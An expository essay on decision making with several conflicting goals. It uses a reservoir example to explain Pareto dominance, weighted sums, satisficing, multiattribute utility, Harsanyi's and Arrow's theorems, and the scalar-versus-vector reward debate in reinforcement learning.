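# Optimising and satisficing with several conflicting goals

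## The decision problem and the two approaches

Multi-objective decision making is the study of choices in which several goals matter and no available option is best on all of them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied such choices, as have people in operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan and run complex systems. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) gives the everyday example of a traveller who wants a trip that is fast, cheap and convenient but probably can't have all three.

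The two main approaches are optimising and satisficing. An optimiser combines the goals into one ranking and takes the top option. A satisficer sets a level for each goal and accepts an option that reaches them all, without checking whether a better one exists. The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave satisficing its first mathematical form in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", appeared a year later.

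### A reservoir with four plans

Dams are a common example in this literature. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe operators who store water in winter and spring so that farmers downstream can irrigate later in the year. A fuller lake behind the dam makes floods more likely, and people on the shore want a water level that suits recreation and the local environment. Hydropower and navigation are further goals. A simplified version with two goals and four plans can show how the methods differ.

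| Plan | Water for farms | Habitat for fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

Each column scores the plans on one objective (or goal), which is one respect in which the manager judges them. Higher scores are better in both columns. A plan's list of scores is its outcome vector, so plan A has the outcome vector (10, 2). The two columns have different units, so a 5 for farms need not be worth the same as a 5 for fish. Someone could double every fish score without changing any fact about the river.

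The manager picks a plan each season, and the scores add up. A season of A followed by a season of B yields (10 + 5, 2 + 5) = (15, 7). This total, objective by objective, is the return. A rule saying which plan to use in each situation is a policy. (Hayes and colleagues use a more general return in which later scores count for less; in the reservoir every season counts the same.)

Some options can be compared without deciding whether farms or fish matter more. An option x dominates another option y if x is at least as good on every objective (xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i) and better on at least one (xᵢ > yᵢ for some i). B dominates D because it is better for both farms and fish. No other option in the table dominates another. A is better than D for farms but worse for fish, and C is better than D for fish but worse for farms. The Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto,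 is the set of options that no available option dominates. Here it consists of A, B and C.

D is off the frontier only because B is available. If engineers found that the dam could not run plan B, D would join A and C on the frontier. Emmerich and Deutz show the same effect with four cars and a buyer who cares about price and top speed. A BMW (50,000 euros, 210 km/h) dominates a Lincoln limousine (60,000 euros, 130 km/h), but if the buyer refuses to own a silver car, the silver BMW is excluded and the Lincoln moves onto the frontier. The Lincoln also joins the frontier if the buyer starts to care about length, since it is the longest of the four. They argue that adding an objective never pushes an option off the frontier, because if each of two options beats the other on some objective, it still does after another is added. Exact ties are an exception, since two plans with identical scores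 can both be on the frontier until a new objective separates them. Dominance therefore tends to rule out fewer options as a decision-maker lists more goals.

In the reservoir, dominance removes D and then has nothing more to offer. To get from three plans to one, the manager can use a utility function, a rule that turns an outcome vector into one number, higher being better. The most familiar kind is a weighted sum:

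u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much a unit of each objective counts. Hayes and colleagues assume they are positive and sum to 1. With a weight of 0.6 on farms and 0.4 on fish, plan A scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, C scores 5.2, B scores 5 and D scores 4.

A constraint is a limit that an option must respect to be acceptable, regardless of how it performs on other objectives. A typical example is the maximum safe temperature of a chemical reactor. For the reservoir, a law might require a fish score of at least 4. Plan A would then be unacceptable, however much water it supplied to farms.

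### What classical choice theory requires

Picking a plan with a utility function looks easy because the table already contains most of what the manager needs. Classical choice theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, assumes such a table. It assumes that the decision-maker knows the options and what each one leads to, or at least how probable each outcome is. It also assumes that the decision-maker can rank all the outcomes. For any two, either one is better or they are equally good (completeness), and if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z (transitivity). Preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, neither is better and they are not equally good.

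In *Simon's bounded rationality*, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) call transitivity and completeness the two classical tenets of rationality. If preferences have both properties and meet some further technical conditions, a utility function can represent them. Choosing the most preferred option is then the same as maximising that function. I think this is why optimising and being rational are so often treated as the same idea.

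Simon then lists three classical rules for choosing, which depend on what the decision-maker knows. If the outcomes are certain, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest pay-off. If only their probabilities are known, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest average pay-off. If even the probabilities are unknown, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A manager who can't foresee next winter's rain would have to use averages or worst cases, and would need a separate table for each kind of winter.

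Simon objected that people lack the knowledge and computing power to follow the classical rules. The rules require them to specify exactly what each option could bring, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and then to rank all the results in one consistent order. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. This is a fairly weak argument against the classical picture, as Simon acknowledges. He relies on introspection and "casual empiricism", and allows that the unconscious mind might be better at deciding than the conscious one.

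The point about computing power is better supported. Simon took two chess positions from the middle of a game and estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Looking only for clearly won positions cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100. Faster machines don't remove the difficulty altogether. In *Multi-Objective Search*, a survey of path-finding with several objectives, Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2025) note that the number of routes on the frontier can grow exponentially with the size of the map. Computing the whole frontier is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on every large case.

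With several goals, a person can also know all the facts and still be stuck. Simon's example is someone comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, which are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. This person lacks a set of weights. Seventy years later, Salzman and colleagues raise the same problem when they write that a weighted sum requires reliable information about how much of one objective the decision-maker would give up for another, which the algorithm often doesn't have. The alternative they describe is to compute the frontier first and let the decision-maker choose from it. This is manageable with A, B and C, but on a large road network the frontier may contain thousands of routes.

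Giarlotta and Petralia trace criticism of economic man like Simon's back to economists of the late nineteenth century. Simon contributed a different procedure, described in enough detail for others to study.

### What each procedure picks

An optimiser ranks all four plans by one measure and chooses the highest. It chooses plan A with weights of 0.6 for farms and 0.4 for fish, and plan C with the weights swapped. If the utility function is the lower of a plan's two scores, it chooses plan B.

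A satisficer starts by setting an aspiration level for each objective, which is the lowest score that would satisfy the decision-maker. Suppose the manager sets both levels at 4, examines the plans one at a time and takes the first that reaches both. In alphabetical order, the manager rejects A for its fish score and accepts B. In reverse order, the manager accepts D at once and never learns that B is better for both farms and fish. An optimiser with the full table and a positive weight on each goal would not choose D over B. However, the satisficer needs no weights and may examine only one plan.

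A constraint-satisfier looks for any plan within the limits. If the only limit is a fish score of at least 4, B, C and D all qualify, and the procedure gives no reason to prefer any one of them. People often combine a constraint with an objective, for example by choosing the plan with the most farm water among those three, which is B.

Mathematically, an aspiration level and a constraint can be the same inequality. Simon makes this point with linear programming, a method for planning under limits such as the size of a workforce or the capacity of steel mills. Checking whether a plan stays within the limits is a separate computation from finding the best such plan. If the planner asks only that the pay-off exceed some amount, that requirement becomes one more limit to check, and the planner no longer has to search for the best plan. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level and may raise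 or lower it, while a constraint such as a legal minimum holds whether or not anyone is satisfied with it.

Real projects also mix the approaches. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers often build an automated controller. The engineers attach a number to each good or bad event, let the machine optimise the total, and change the numbers until the resulting behaviour is acceptable. They are, in effect, satisficing with a machine that optimises. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineers see only a few of the possible trade-offs this way, so an acceptable result may be arbitrarily far from the best one.

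### Three meanings of path-dependence

Something is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events or choices, not only on the present situation. In decisions with several goals, the term has three meanings.

**The value of an outcome can depend on history.** Three seasons of plan A may leave the fish stock so low that a habitat score of 5 decides whether it survives, while the same score might hardly matter after three seasons of plan C. A weighted sum of the running totals misses this because a 5 adds the same amount whatever came before it. Simon noted that the pay-off from a choice may depend on earlier choices, and suggested scoring each choice twice, once for what it yields now and once for the position it leaves the decision-maker in. Tastes can also change with experience, as when people learn how much they like cheese by eating it. Hayes and colleagues give an example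 from military purchasing, where a government that changes its plans midway pays to wind down one production line, start another and retrain its personnel.

**The standard of acceptability can depend on history.** Simon proposed that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, though he called this a vague principle. Giarlotta and Petralia illustrate it with a house seller who lowers the acceptable price after a run of low bids. A reservoir manager who begins by asking for 6 on both objectives finds no plan that qualifies, lowers both levels to 5, and accepts B. With the same river and plans, a manager who began at 4 might have settled for D.

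**The result of a procedure can depend on the order of its steps.** The simplest case is the satisficer who gets B or D depending on where the search begins. Sometimes circumstances fix the order, as when offers for a house arrive one by one. In other cases, Simon admitted, no theory predicted which option a person would examine first. *Path dependence in Operational Research* (Hämäläinen and Lahtinen, 2016) applies the idea to a whole analysis, including who is on the team, how they frame the problem and how they collect people's preferences.

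Careful trade-offs don't remove the problem. In the even swaps method, a decision-maker changes an option's score on one objective and names a change on another that would exactly make up for it, repeating this until one option is clearly best. Suppose a manager thinks, on reflection, that A (10, 2) and B (5, 5) are equally good, but feels losses more keenly than gains. Asked how much farm water to give up to raise A's fish score from 2 to 5, the manager offers only 4 units, which turns A into (6, 5), and A now dominates B. Asked instead how much fish habitat to give up to raise B's farm score from 5 to 10, the manager offers only 2 units, which turns B into (10, 3), and B now dominates A. The manager's values are the same in both cases, so the result depends on which plan is adjusted.

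In *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) report an experiment in which different paths systematically led people to different choices. They attribute this to small biases that accumulate from swap to swap. These are loss aversion, as in the example above, and scale compatibility, a tendency to give extra weight to the objective whose units the person has to answer in.

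The evidence for the best–worst method is more mixed. In this method, a person compares every objective with the most important and the least important, and a formula turns the answers into weights. In *Is the best–worst method path dependent?*, Mazurek, Perzina and colleagues (2023) tested it on 846 Czech and Polish students, using the areas of six shapes in place of objectives so that there was a right answer. Whether students began with the largest shape or the smallest, their average answers put all six in the correct order. When the shapes appeared in a different sequence, two pairs were reversed. Each student completed only one version of the questionnaire, so differences between the groups may explain part of this result.

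## Choosing by weights and utility functions

Dominance removed only one of the four plans for the reservoir. It removes more from a longer list, but each goal the manager adds weakens it. Suppose there are n options, no two tie on any objective, and scores on one objective carry no information about scores on another. Write M(d, n) for the average number of undominated options when there are d objectives. With one objective there is a single best option, so M(1, n) = 1. With more objectives,

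M(d, n) = M(d − 1, 1)/1 + M(d − 1, 2)/2 + … + M(d − 1, n)/n

This follows from ranking the options from best to worst on one objective. Only options ranked above the i-th can dominate it, so it is undominated if none of them beats it on all the remaining d − 1 objectives. On average, M(d − 1, i) of the first i options are undominated within that group on those objectives, and the i-th is as likely as any other to be one of them. Its probability of being undominated is therefore M(d − 1, i)/i, and summing these probabilities over all the options gives the expected number of undominated options.

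For 100 options and two objectives, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5. It is about 14 for three objectives, 28 for four and 44 for five. In *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005) use the same formula to predict how long database searches take. They also note that the count falls when many options share the same scores.

With enough objectives, dominance removes almost no options. The chance that one option beats another on all of 13 independent objectives is 1 in 8,192. Since 100 options form 9,900 ordered pairs, dominance removes about one option on average. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that for a large number of options n, dominance typically stops removing any once the number of objectives exceeds about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of n. Real decisions can have that many objectives. Hayes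 and colleagues cite an analysis with about seventeen for the purchase of a single tank.

Real scores are rarely independent, though. Hotels with good rooms near the beach tend to be expensive, and this kind of negative correlation enlarges the frontier. *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions* (Shang and Kitsuregawa, 2013) models it by keeping only options whose scores add up to nearly the same total. Of 100 such options, at least about 17 are undominated on two objectives and 46 on three. If every option has exactly the same total, all 100 are undominated, because any gain on one goal means a loss on another. The difference from the independent case also grows with the number of options. A million options leave about 14 on a two-objective frontier if the scores are independent, and at least about 1,770 in Shang and Kitsuregawa's model.

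So the choice usually has to depend mostly on weights, or something like them, and these can greatly affect the result. The *Places Rated Almanac* of 1985 scored 329 American metropolitan areas on nine dimensions, such as climate and housing, and ranked them by adding the scores with equal weights. Bentley, Clarkson and Levine (1993) report in *Fast Linear Expected-Time Algorithms for Computing Maxima and Convex Hulls* that other weights could put any of 134 areas first and any of 150 last. Allen and Sharpe (2005) recall in *Demonstration of Ranking Issues for Students* that critics immediately faulted the almanac for ignoring how much consumers cared about each dimension. Allen and Sharpe also used equal weights when they ranked 147 towns around Boston for a magazine, because they had no up-to-date survey of public priorities.

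### Building a utility function from trade-offs

The standard way to find better weights comes from *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa. They address a "confused decision maker" who faces trade-offs between incommensurable objectives. An analyst questions this person to build a common scale for the objectives. Keeney's survey *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) describes uses of the approach in siting airports and power plants, in medical treatment and in personal investment.

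The analyst lists the objectives, then tests them for preferential independence. A group of objectives is preferentially independent of the rest if the manager's preferences between options that differ only within the group don't depend on the scores the options share on the rest. Suppose the dam also generates power, and the manager would give up 2 units of fish habitat for 3 of farm water. The analyst asks whether the manager would still make that trade when power is scarce. If the farmers' pumps run on electricity from the dam, the manager might not, because water the farmers can't pump is worth little to them. Farm water and fish habitat, as a group, would then fail the test. Objectives are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them passes.

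Next the analyst scales each objective from 0 for the worst score in the table to 1 for the best. A farm score of 2 becomes 0 and a score of 10 becomes 1. The score that becomes 0.5 is the one at which the manager would give up as much fish habitat to move from 2 to that score as to move from it to 10. Analysts often leave out fish habitat and ask only which farm score feels halfway. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2022) debate what this shortcut assumes. Smith argues that mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive function. Dyer agrees, but replies that anyone who scales the objectives separately also assumes that people can judge how strongly they prefer one thing to another, not only which they prefer.

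The weights come from a further trade-off. Suppose value rises in a straight line from 2 to 10 on both scales, so that a score of 6 is halfway. The analyst describes a plan that scores 2 on both goals and asks whether the manager would rather raise farms or fish to 10. The manager chooses farms, and judges that raising farm water to 6 would be worth as much as raising fish habitat to 10. Half the farm range is therefore worth the whole fish range, so the weights are 2/3 for farms and 1/3 for fish. The weighted totals are 0.67 for plan A, 0.38 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.25 for D.

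These weights depend on the ranges in the table, so they are not a measure of how important a goal is in general. If plan C dropped out, farm scores would run only from 4 to 10 and fish scores from 2 to 5. The same trade-offs would then produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2, although the manager cares about fish exactly as much as before. Someone who simply asks "how important are fish, out of 100?" is asking a question without a definite answer. (Even careful answers contain errors, which a later section takes up.)

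### When adding up is valid

If outcomes are certain and there are at least three objectives, mutual preferential independence and some technical conditions guarantee that an additive function fits the manager's preferences. With two objectives, mutual preferential independence is not enough, because any manager who always wants more of both satisfies it. The analyst also has to check that trade-offs in different parts of the table are consistent with each other.

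Gambles require more. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives (10, 2) and tails gives (2, 10).
- Heads gives (10, 10) and tails gives (2, 2).

Suppose a manager must choose between two coin tosses, with outcomes scored as (farms, fish). The first gives (10, 10) or (2, 2), and the second gives (10, 2) or (2, 10). Both tosses give farms an even chance of 10 or 2, and fish the same, so an additive utility function must rate them as equally good. A manager who especially wants to avoid a season in which farms and fish both do badly would prefer the second toss, but no choice of weights or scales in an additive function can express that preference.

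Keeney and Raiffa's theory has a replacement for this case. Suppose the manager's preferences between gambles on farm water alone don't depend on the fish score, and the reverse is also true. The utility function then has the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the separate scales for farms and fish, each running from 0 to 1. The last term captures the interaction. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.7, the toss between (10, 2) and (2, 10) is worth 0.7 and the other toss is worth 0.5, as the cautious manager wants. If both are 0.2, each goal is worth little without the other. With straight-line scales, A and C then score 0.2 and B scores 0.23, so the balanced plan wins. When even this form doesn't fit, the analyst can redefine the goals (crops grown, say, in place of water and power) or ask many more questions and fit a more general function.

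### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to favour adding up. It was about combining the preferences of several people, but the mathematics works just as well for several objectives. It has three premises:

- For each objective taken alone, the manager ranks gambles by the average of some utility function, u₁ for farms and u₂ for fish.
- The manager's overall ranking of gambles also satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. It is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. The manager therefore maximises the average of some overall function U.
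- If two gambles are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall. If one is better on some objective and no worse on any other, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that U is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, with positive weights, plus a constant. The Pareto condition implies that the overall value of a gamble depends only on its average u₁ and average u₂. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages all three quantities in the same way, and only a linear function of u₁ and u₂ preserves these averages for every possible mixture.

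The theorem doesn't require the manager to add up raw scores. If the first few units of water and habitat matter most, a score of 5 might be worth 0.6 on each scale. Plan B's total is then 0.6 whatever the weights, while A's total equals the farm weight and C's equals the fish weight. B wins whenever both weights are below 0.6.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to one premise, the axiom about mixing gambles. If two people have equal claims to a prize, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to either of them outright, even though the two outcomes are equally good. The objection is weaker when applied to objectives, because a goal like low cost has no claim to a fair chance, but it remains as strong where the objectives represent groups of people, such as farmers and anglers.

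The Pareto condition is the weaker assumption when the theorem is applied to objectives. For gambles, it requires the manager to treat the two coin tosses above as equally good. That is plausible only if the manager doesn't mind whether a good result for one goal comes with a good or a bad result for another. A manager who does mind can use the interaction term and still obey every axiom of expected utility theory, so those axioms don't require the manager to add up separate utilities for each goal. Completeness is also open to challenge, as is the assumption that the manager's attitude to risk on farm water stays the same when the fish stock is close to collapse.

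### Why no weights select plan B

Many applications skip the careful scaling and put weights directly on the scores. Let w be the weight on farms and 1 − w the weight on fish. Plan A scores 2 + 8w, plan C scores 10 − 8w, and plan B always scores 5. The scores of A and C add up to 12, so one of them is always at least 6. Whatever the weights, B scores at least one point less than the better of A and C, even though no other plan dominates it.

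Indraneel Das and John Dennis explained the geometry in a 1997 paper on the drawbacks of weighted sums. If farm scores are plotted across the page and fish scores up it, points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line for any given weights. To maximise the sum, we slide this line up and to the right until it touches the last available plan. Changing the weights only tilts the line. The segment from A to C passes through (6, 6), while B sits at (5, 5), in a dent behind it, so a line through B always has A or C ahead of it. Das and Dennis also showed that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced results, even on a frontier without dents. In the reservoir, every weight below one half selects C and every weight above it selects A. A manager who looks for a compromise by adjusting the weights will jump from one extreme to the other, and could easily conclude that no compromise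 exists.

The dent disappears if the manager can randomise and cares only about averages. Tossing a coin between A and C each season yields (6, 6) on average, which dominates B. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this fact. With a finite number of situations and actions, the average returns of all randomised policies form a shape with flat sides and no dents, and every undominated point on it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. But the weights may still not single out the point the manager wants, because A, C and every mixture of them tie when the weights are equal.

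Whether averages are what matters depends on the case. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who might want to balance time, cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. The coin toss produces (6, 6) only as an average over many seasons, never in a single season, so it doesn't work for fish that need some habitat every year.

### Rules that do select plan B

Other utility functions pick B directly. One multiplies the scores. Another measures how far each plan falls short of the ideal point, which combines the best available score on every objective and is (10, 10) here. The Chebyshev distance, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, is the largest weighted shortfall on any objective, and the manager picks the plan for which it is smallest. With equal weights the results are:

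| Plan | Average of scores | Product of scores | Largest shortfall from (10, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10, 2) | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| B (5, 5) | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C (2, 10) | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| D (4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 6 |

The product doesn't depend on units, an advantage that Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) mention in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Doubling every fish score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same doubling changes the winner under a weighted sum from A to C, unless someone adjusts the weights. But the product does depend on where zero is. Adding 10 to every fish score makes the products 120 for A, 75 for B and 40 for C, so A wins. The same addition doesn't change the order of the weighted sums. Multiplying scores therefore requires a meaningful zero, such as no habitat at all.

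The Chebyshev rule also uses weights, but with this rule every option on a finite frontier can be selected by some set of weights, provided the ideal point is set slightly beyond the best scores. If the weights add up to 1, the rule selects A when the farm weight is above about 0.62, C when it is below about 0.38, and B in between. The rule's weakness is that it depends only on the worst shortfall, so a new plan scoring (5, 8) would tie with B despite being better for fish and equal for farms. Adding a small multiple of the total shortfall breaks such ties in favour of the better plan.

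All of these rules are still forms of optimising. B defeats weighted sums of raw scores, which are only one kind of utility function.

### Can one number carry every goal?

That distinction matters in a dispute about reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They wrote that this reward, a single number at each step, can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and they regarded methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

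Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this has the relationship backwards. A single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry, so a method for lists also covers single rewards. They also noted that weighted sums can miss parts of the frontier, as with plan B. This is correct, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' whole claim, because they said that a single reward could represent risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities too. Vamplew and colleagues added that no single number can represent some preferences, such as a strict priority for one goal over another. That is true when scores vary continuously, but for a short list like the four plans, numbering them from worst to best is enough.

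Choices made over several steps cause a further problem, because the standard method adds up the rewards from each step. A season of A followed by a season of C gives a total of (12, 12), with a product of 144, while two seasons of B give (10, 10), with a product of 100. But a program that receives the product as its reward each season would choose B twice, because those rewards add up to 50 instead of 40. Hayes and colleagues raise this problem for non-linear utility functions generally, and a later section discusses it further.

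Vamplew and colleagues also cite biology as evidence against a single objective. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and their brains assign more value to food when they are hungry. This is weak evidence, since a single number can also depend on how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution, which they describe as optimising for reproductive fitness alone, produced creatures with many drives, and that an artificial agent might develop something similar. They reply that building in the separate objectives is more practical than waiting for an agent to discover them.

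The practical case for separate scores is stronger. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that destroys a vase. If its owner asked why it didn't swerve, a robot with a single reward could report only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. A robot with separate scores could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner could then judge whether the robot misestimated the risk or gave it the wrong weight. Separate scores also help when priorities change. An agent that has learnt a policy for each possible trade-off can switch to the right one immediately, while an agent trained only on the total has to learn again.

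Hayes and colleagues also compare two studies of a machine clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The later study tried several utility functions, and some of them produced better policies than the original. This single case shows only that the original designers had chosen a poor combination, but it fits the complaint that designers who fix a single reward in advance are guessing at its effects. For instance, doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity a power station produces.

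An agent that scores each objective separately still has to choose, so someone must supply a utility function or pick a policy from the frontier. Scoring objectives separately also takes more computation. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most studies use two to four. A well-known psychological theory of basic human values lists ten values. With ten objectives, about 90 of 100 independent options would be on the frontier.

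## Choosing when only rankings are available

Every utility function in the last section depended on the size of the scores, but often a decision-maker knows only their order. When a ban on CFCs forced refrigerator makers to find a new coolant in the 1990s, safety codes sorted the candidates into three classes of flammability and two of toxicity. Such classes show that one coolant is more flammable than another, but not by how much, or how much extra flammability is worth accepting for a shorter life in the atmosphere. The engineers had to make that trade-off, because more hydrogen in a coolant makes it break down sooner in the air but also makes it easier to ignite.

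With two objectives, rankings show almost nothing beyond which options are dominated. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch government planned to dam an estuary called the Eastern Scheldt. The dam was the safest option and the worst for wildlife, while higher dikes around the estuary were the least safe and the best for wildlife. A storm barrier that normally stays open came second on both, so no option beat another on both objectives. The barrier would be an excellent choice if it were nearly as safe as the dam and nearly as good for wildlife as the dikes. It would be a poor choice if it were nearly as bad as the worst option on each objective, but the rankings would be the same in both cases.

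### A cycle with three objectives

A third objective makes majorities possible, so the reservoir manager could prefer whichever plan is better on more objectives. Suppose the third objective is hydropower and there are three new plans, X, Y and Z.

| Objective | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farms | X | Y | Z |
| Fish | Y | Z | X |
| Power | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on farms and power, Y beats Z on farms and fish, and Z beats X on fish and power. Whichever plan the manager picks, another is better on two of the three objectives, so majority rule gives no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle among voters in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

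The manager could compare two plans, keep the winner and compare it with the third, but the final choice would depend on which two plans were compared first. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y.

People's preferences sometimes form cycles like this when experimenters ask about one pair of options at a time. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, explained such cycles as the result of choosing whichever option is better on more criteria. The paper also concluded that in many economic situations no utility function fits people's preferences even approximately. If May is right, someone can apply a simple rule without making a mistake and still end up with cyclic preferences.

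### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He had voters in mind, but the proof works equally well with objectives in their place. Each objective supplies a complete and transitive ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and a procedure turns these rankings into an overall one. Arrow considered five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
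- **Ordering.** The overall ranking is complete and transitive. It may contain ties but not cycles.
- **Weak Pareto.** If one option is better than another on every objective, it is better overall.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No objective always gets its way. A dictator is an objective for which "better on this objective" always implies "better overall", whatever the other rankings are.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two options depends only on how each objective ranks those two.

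Arrow proved that no procedure satisfies all five when there are at least three options.

The case of two objectives shows why. Suppose X is better than Y for farms and worse for fish, and the procedure puts X first. Suppose also that a plan Z is worse than Y for both, but better than X for fish. X is above Y, and Y is above Z by weak Pareto, so X must be above Z. X is better than Z only for farms, and by independence the position of Y can't matter, so the procedure must put X above Z whenever X is better for farms and worse for fish. Repeating the step with the plans in different positions extends the result to every pair, which makes farms a dictator. If the procedure had put Y first, fish would have become the dictator. If it had tied X and Y, X would still have to be above Z, and the same steps would then put X above Y, contradicting the tie.

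### Which conditions bind a single decision-maker

Arrow defended his conditions as requirements on a society, and some of the reasons for them no longer apply when the rankings come from one person's goals.

Unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to question. Voters might rank the options in any order, but cost can rank a given set of plans in only one way. The philosopher Susan Hurley made this point about moral values, which, unlike people, cannot "change their minds" about the options. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Morreau argues similarly that the criteria for choosing between scientific theories, such as the Copernican and Ptolemaic accounts of the planets, can rank the rivals in only a few ways.

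Some restricted patterns of rankings also rule out cycles. Suppose the plans differ only in how much water they release in summer: low, medium or high. For boating on the lake, low is best, then medium, then high. For farms, the order is reversed. For fish, medium is best, then high, then low. Each objective has one best release, and plans rank lower as their release moves away from it in either direction. Medium beats each of the others by two objectives to one, and high beats low, so majority rule ranks the plans medium, high, low. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule never produces a cycle for patterns of this kind if the number of rankings is odd.

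This helps a manager with one table, but not someone designing a method for every future dam. Even the manager may have trouble, because later theorems establish a similar impossibility for a single set of rankings if it is varied enough. These theorems replace independence with the condition that a method must treat two pairs of options alike whenever every objective ranks both pairs the same way. A manager who has only rankings would have little reason to treat such pairs differently.

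Ordering is a more compelling condition, because without it there may be no best option, as the cycle shows. A manager could relax it slightly by requiring only "better than", and not "equally good", to be transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, some group of objectives then has a special role. An option is better overall than another if it is better on every objective in the group, and it cannot be worse overall if it is better on any of them. If the group contains every objective, the result is very close to dominance, except that options are declared tied when the objectives conflict.

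Weak Pareto is hard for anyone to reject if the list of objectives is complete. Non-dictatorship is different, because a goal has no right to a fair say. A manager may let safety decide everything and use the other goals only to break ties. In the Eastern Scheldt this would have meant choosing the dam, however small its advantage over the barrier and however great the damage to wildlife. (A later section covers strict priorities.)

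One argument for independence is that procedures without it encourage voters to lie about their preferences. That argument mostly doesn't apply when the rankings come from objectives instead of voters, though an analyst who wants a certain result might still tamper with the list of options. The better argument is that a choice between two plans shouldn't depend on whether someone happened to think of a third.

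Engineers disagree about how much Arrow's theorem applies to them. In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, Scott and Antonsson (1999) argue that it applies only indirectly to design, since designers compare degrees of preference and not just rankings. Their argument is good when those comparisons are sound, but it doesn't help a team that has only attached numbers to its rankings.

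Keeney and Raiffa's method is consistent with Arrow's theorem for a similar reason. It starts from trade-offs the manager can already make, whereas the theorem concerns someone who has only the separate rankings and hopes to derive overall preferences from them.

### Comparing across objectives

More detailed scores on each objective are not enough to escape the theorem. The manager might know that moving from plan X to plan Y would help fish twice as much as moving from Z to X would hurt them. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a version of the impossibility remains unless the manager can also compare gains for fish with gains for farms.

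A manager who can compare gains across objectives can use weighted sums. One who can compare only levels, judging for example that one plan is worse for fish than another is for farms, can use maximin, which means choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad. In car design, this might mean comparing the poor safety of an ordinary seat belt, which people forget to fasten, with the driver's lack of freedom under an automatic system that won't let the car start until the belt is fastened. Maximin requires no trade-offs, but it can lead to strange choices. If safety is a design's weakest point, maximin rules out any change that makes the car even slightly less safe, however much freedom the driver gains.

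Grades are another way to compare levels. Here are grades that fit the cycle above exactly:

| Plan | Farms | Fish | Power | Middle grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Excellent | Poor | Good | Good |
| Y | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Z | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

Ranking plans by their middle grade puts X first. When the number of objectives is odd and at least three, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But the rule requires "good" to mean the same for fish as for power. If a biologist and an engineer use different standards, the grades may carry no more information than the rankings did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theorem closely related to Arrow's then applies.

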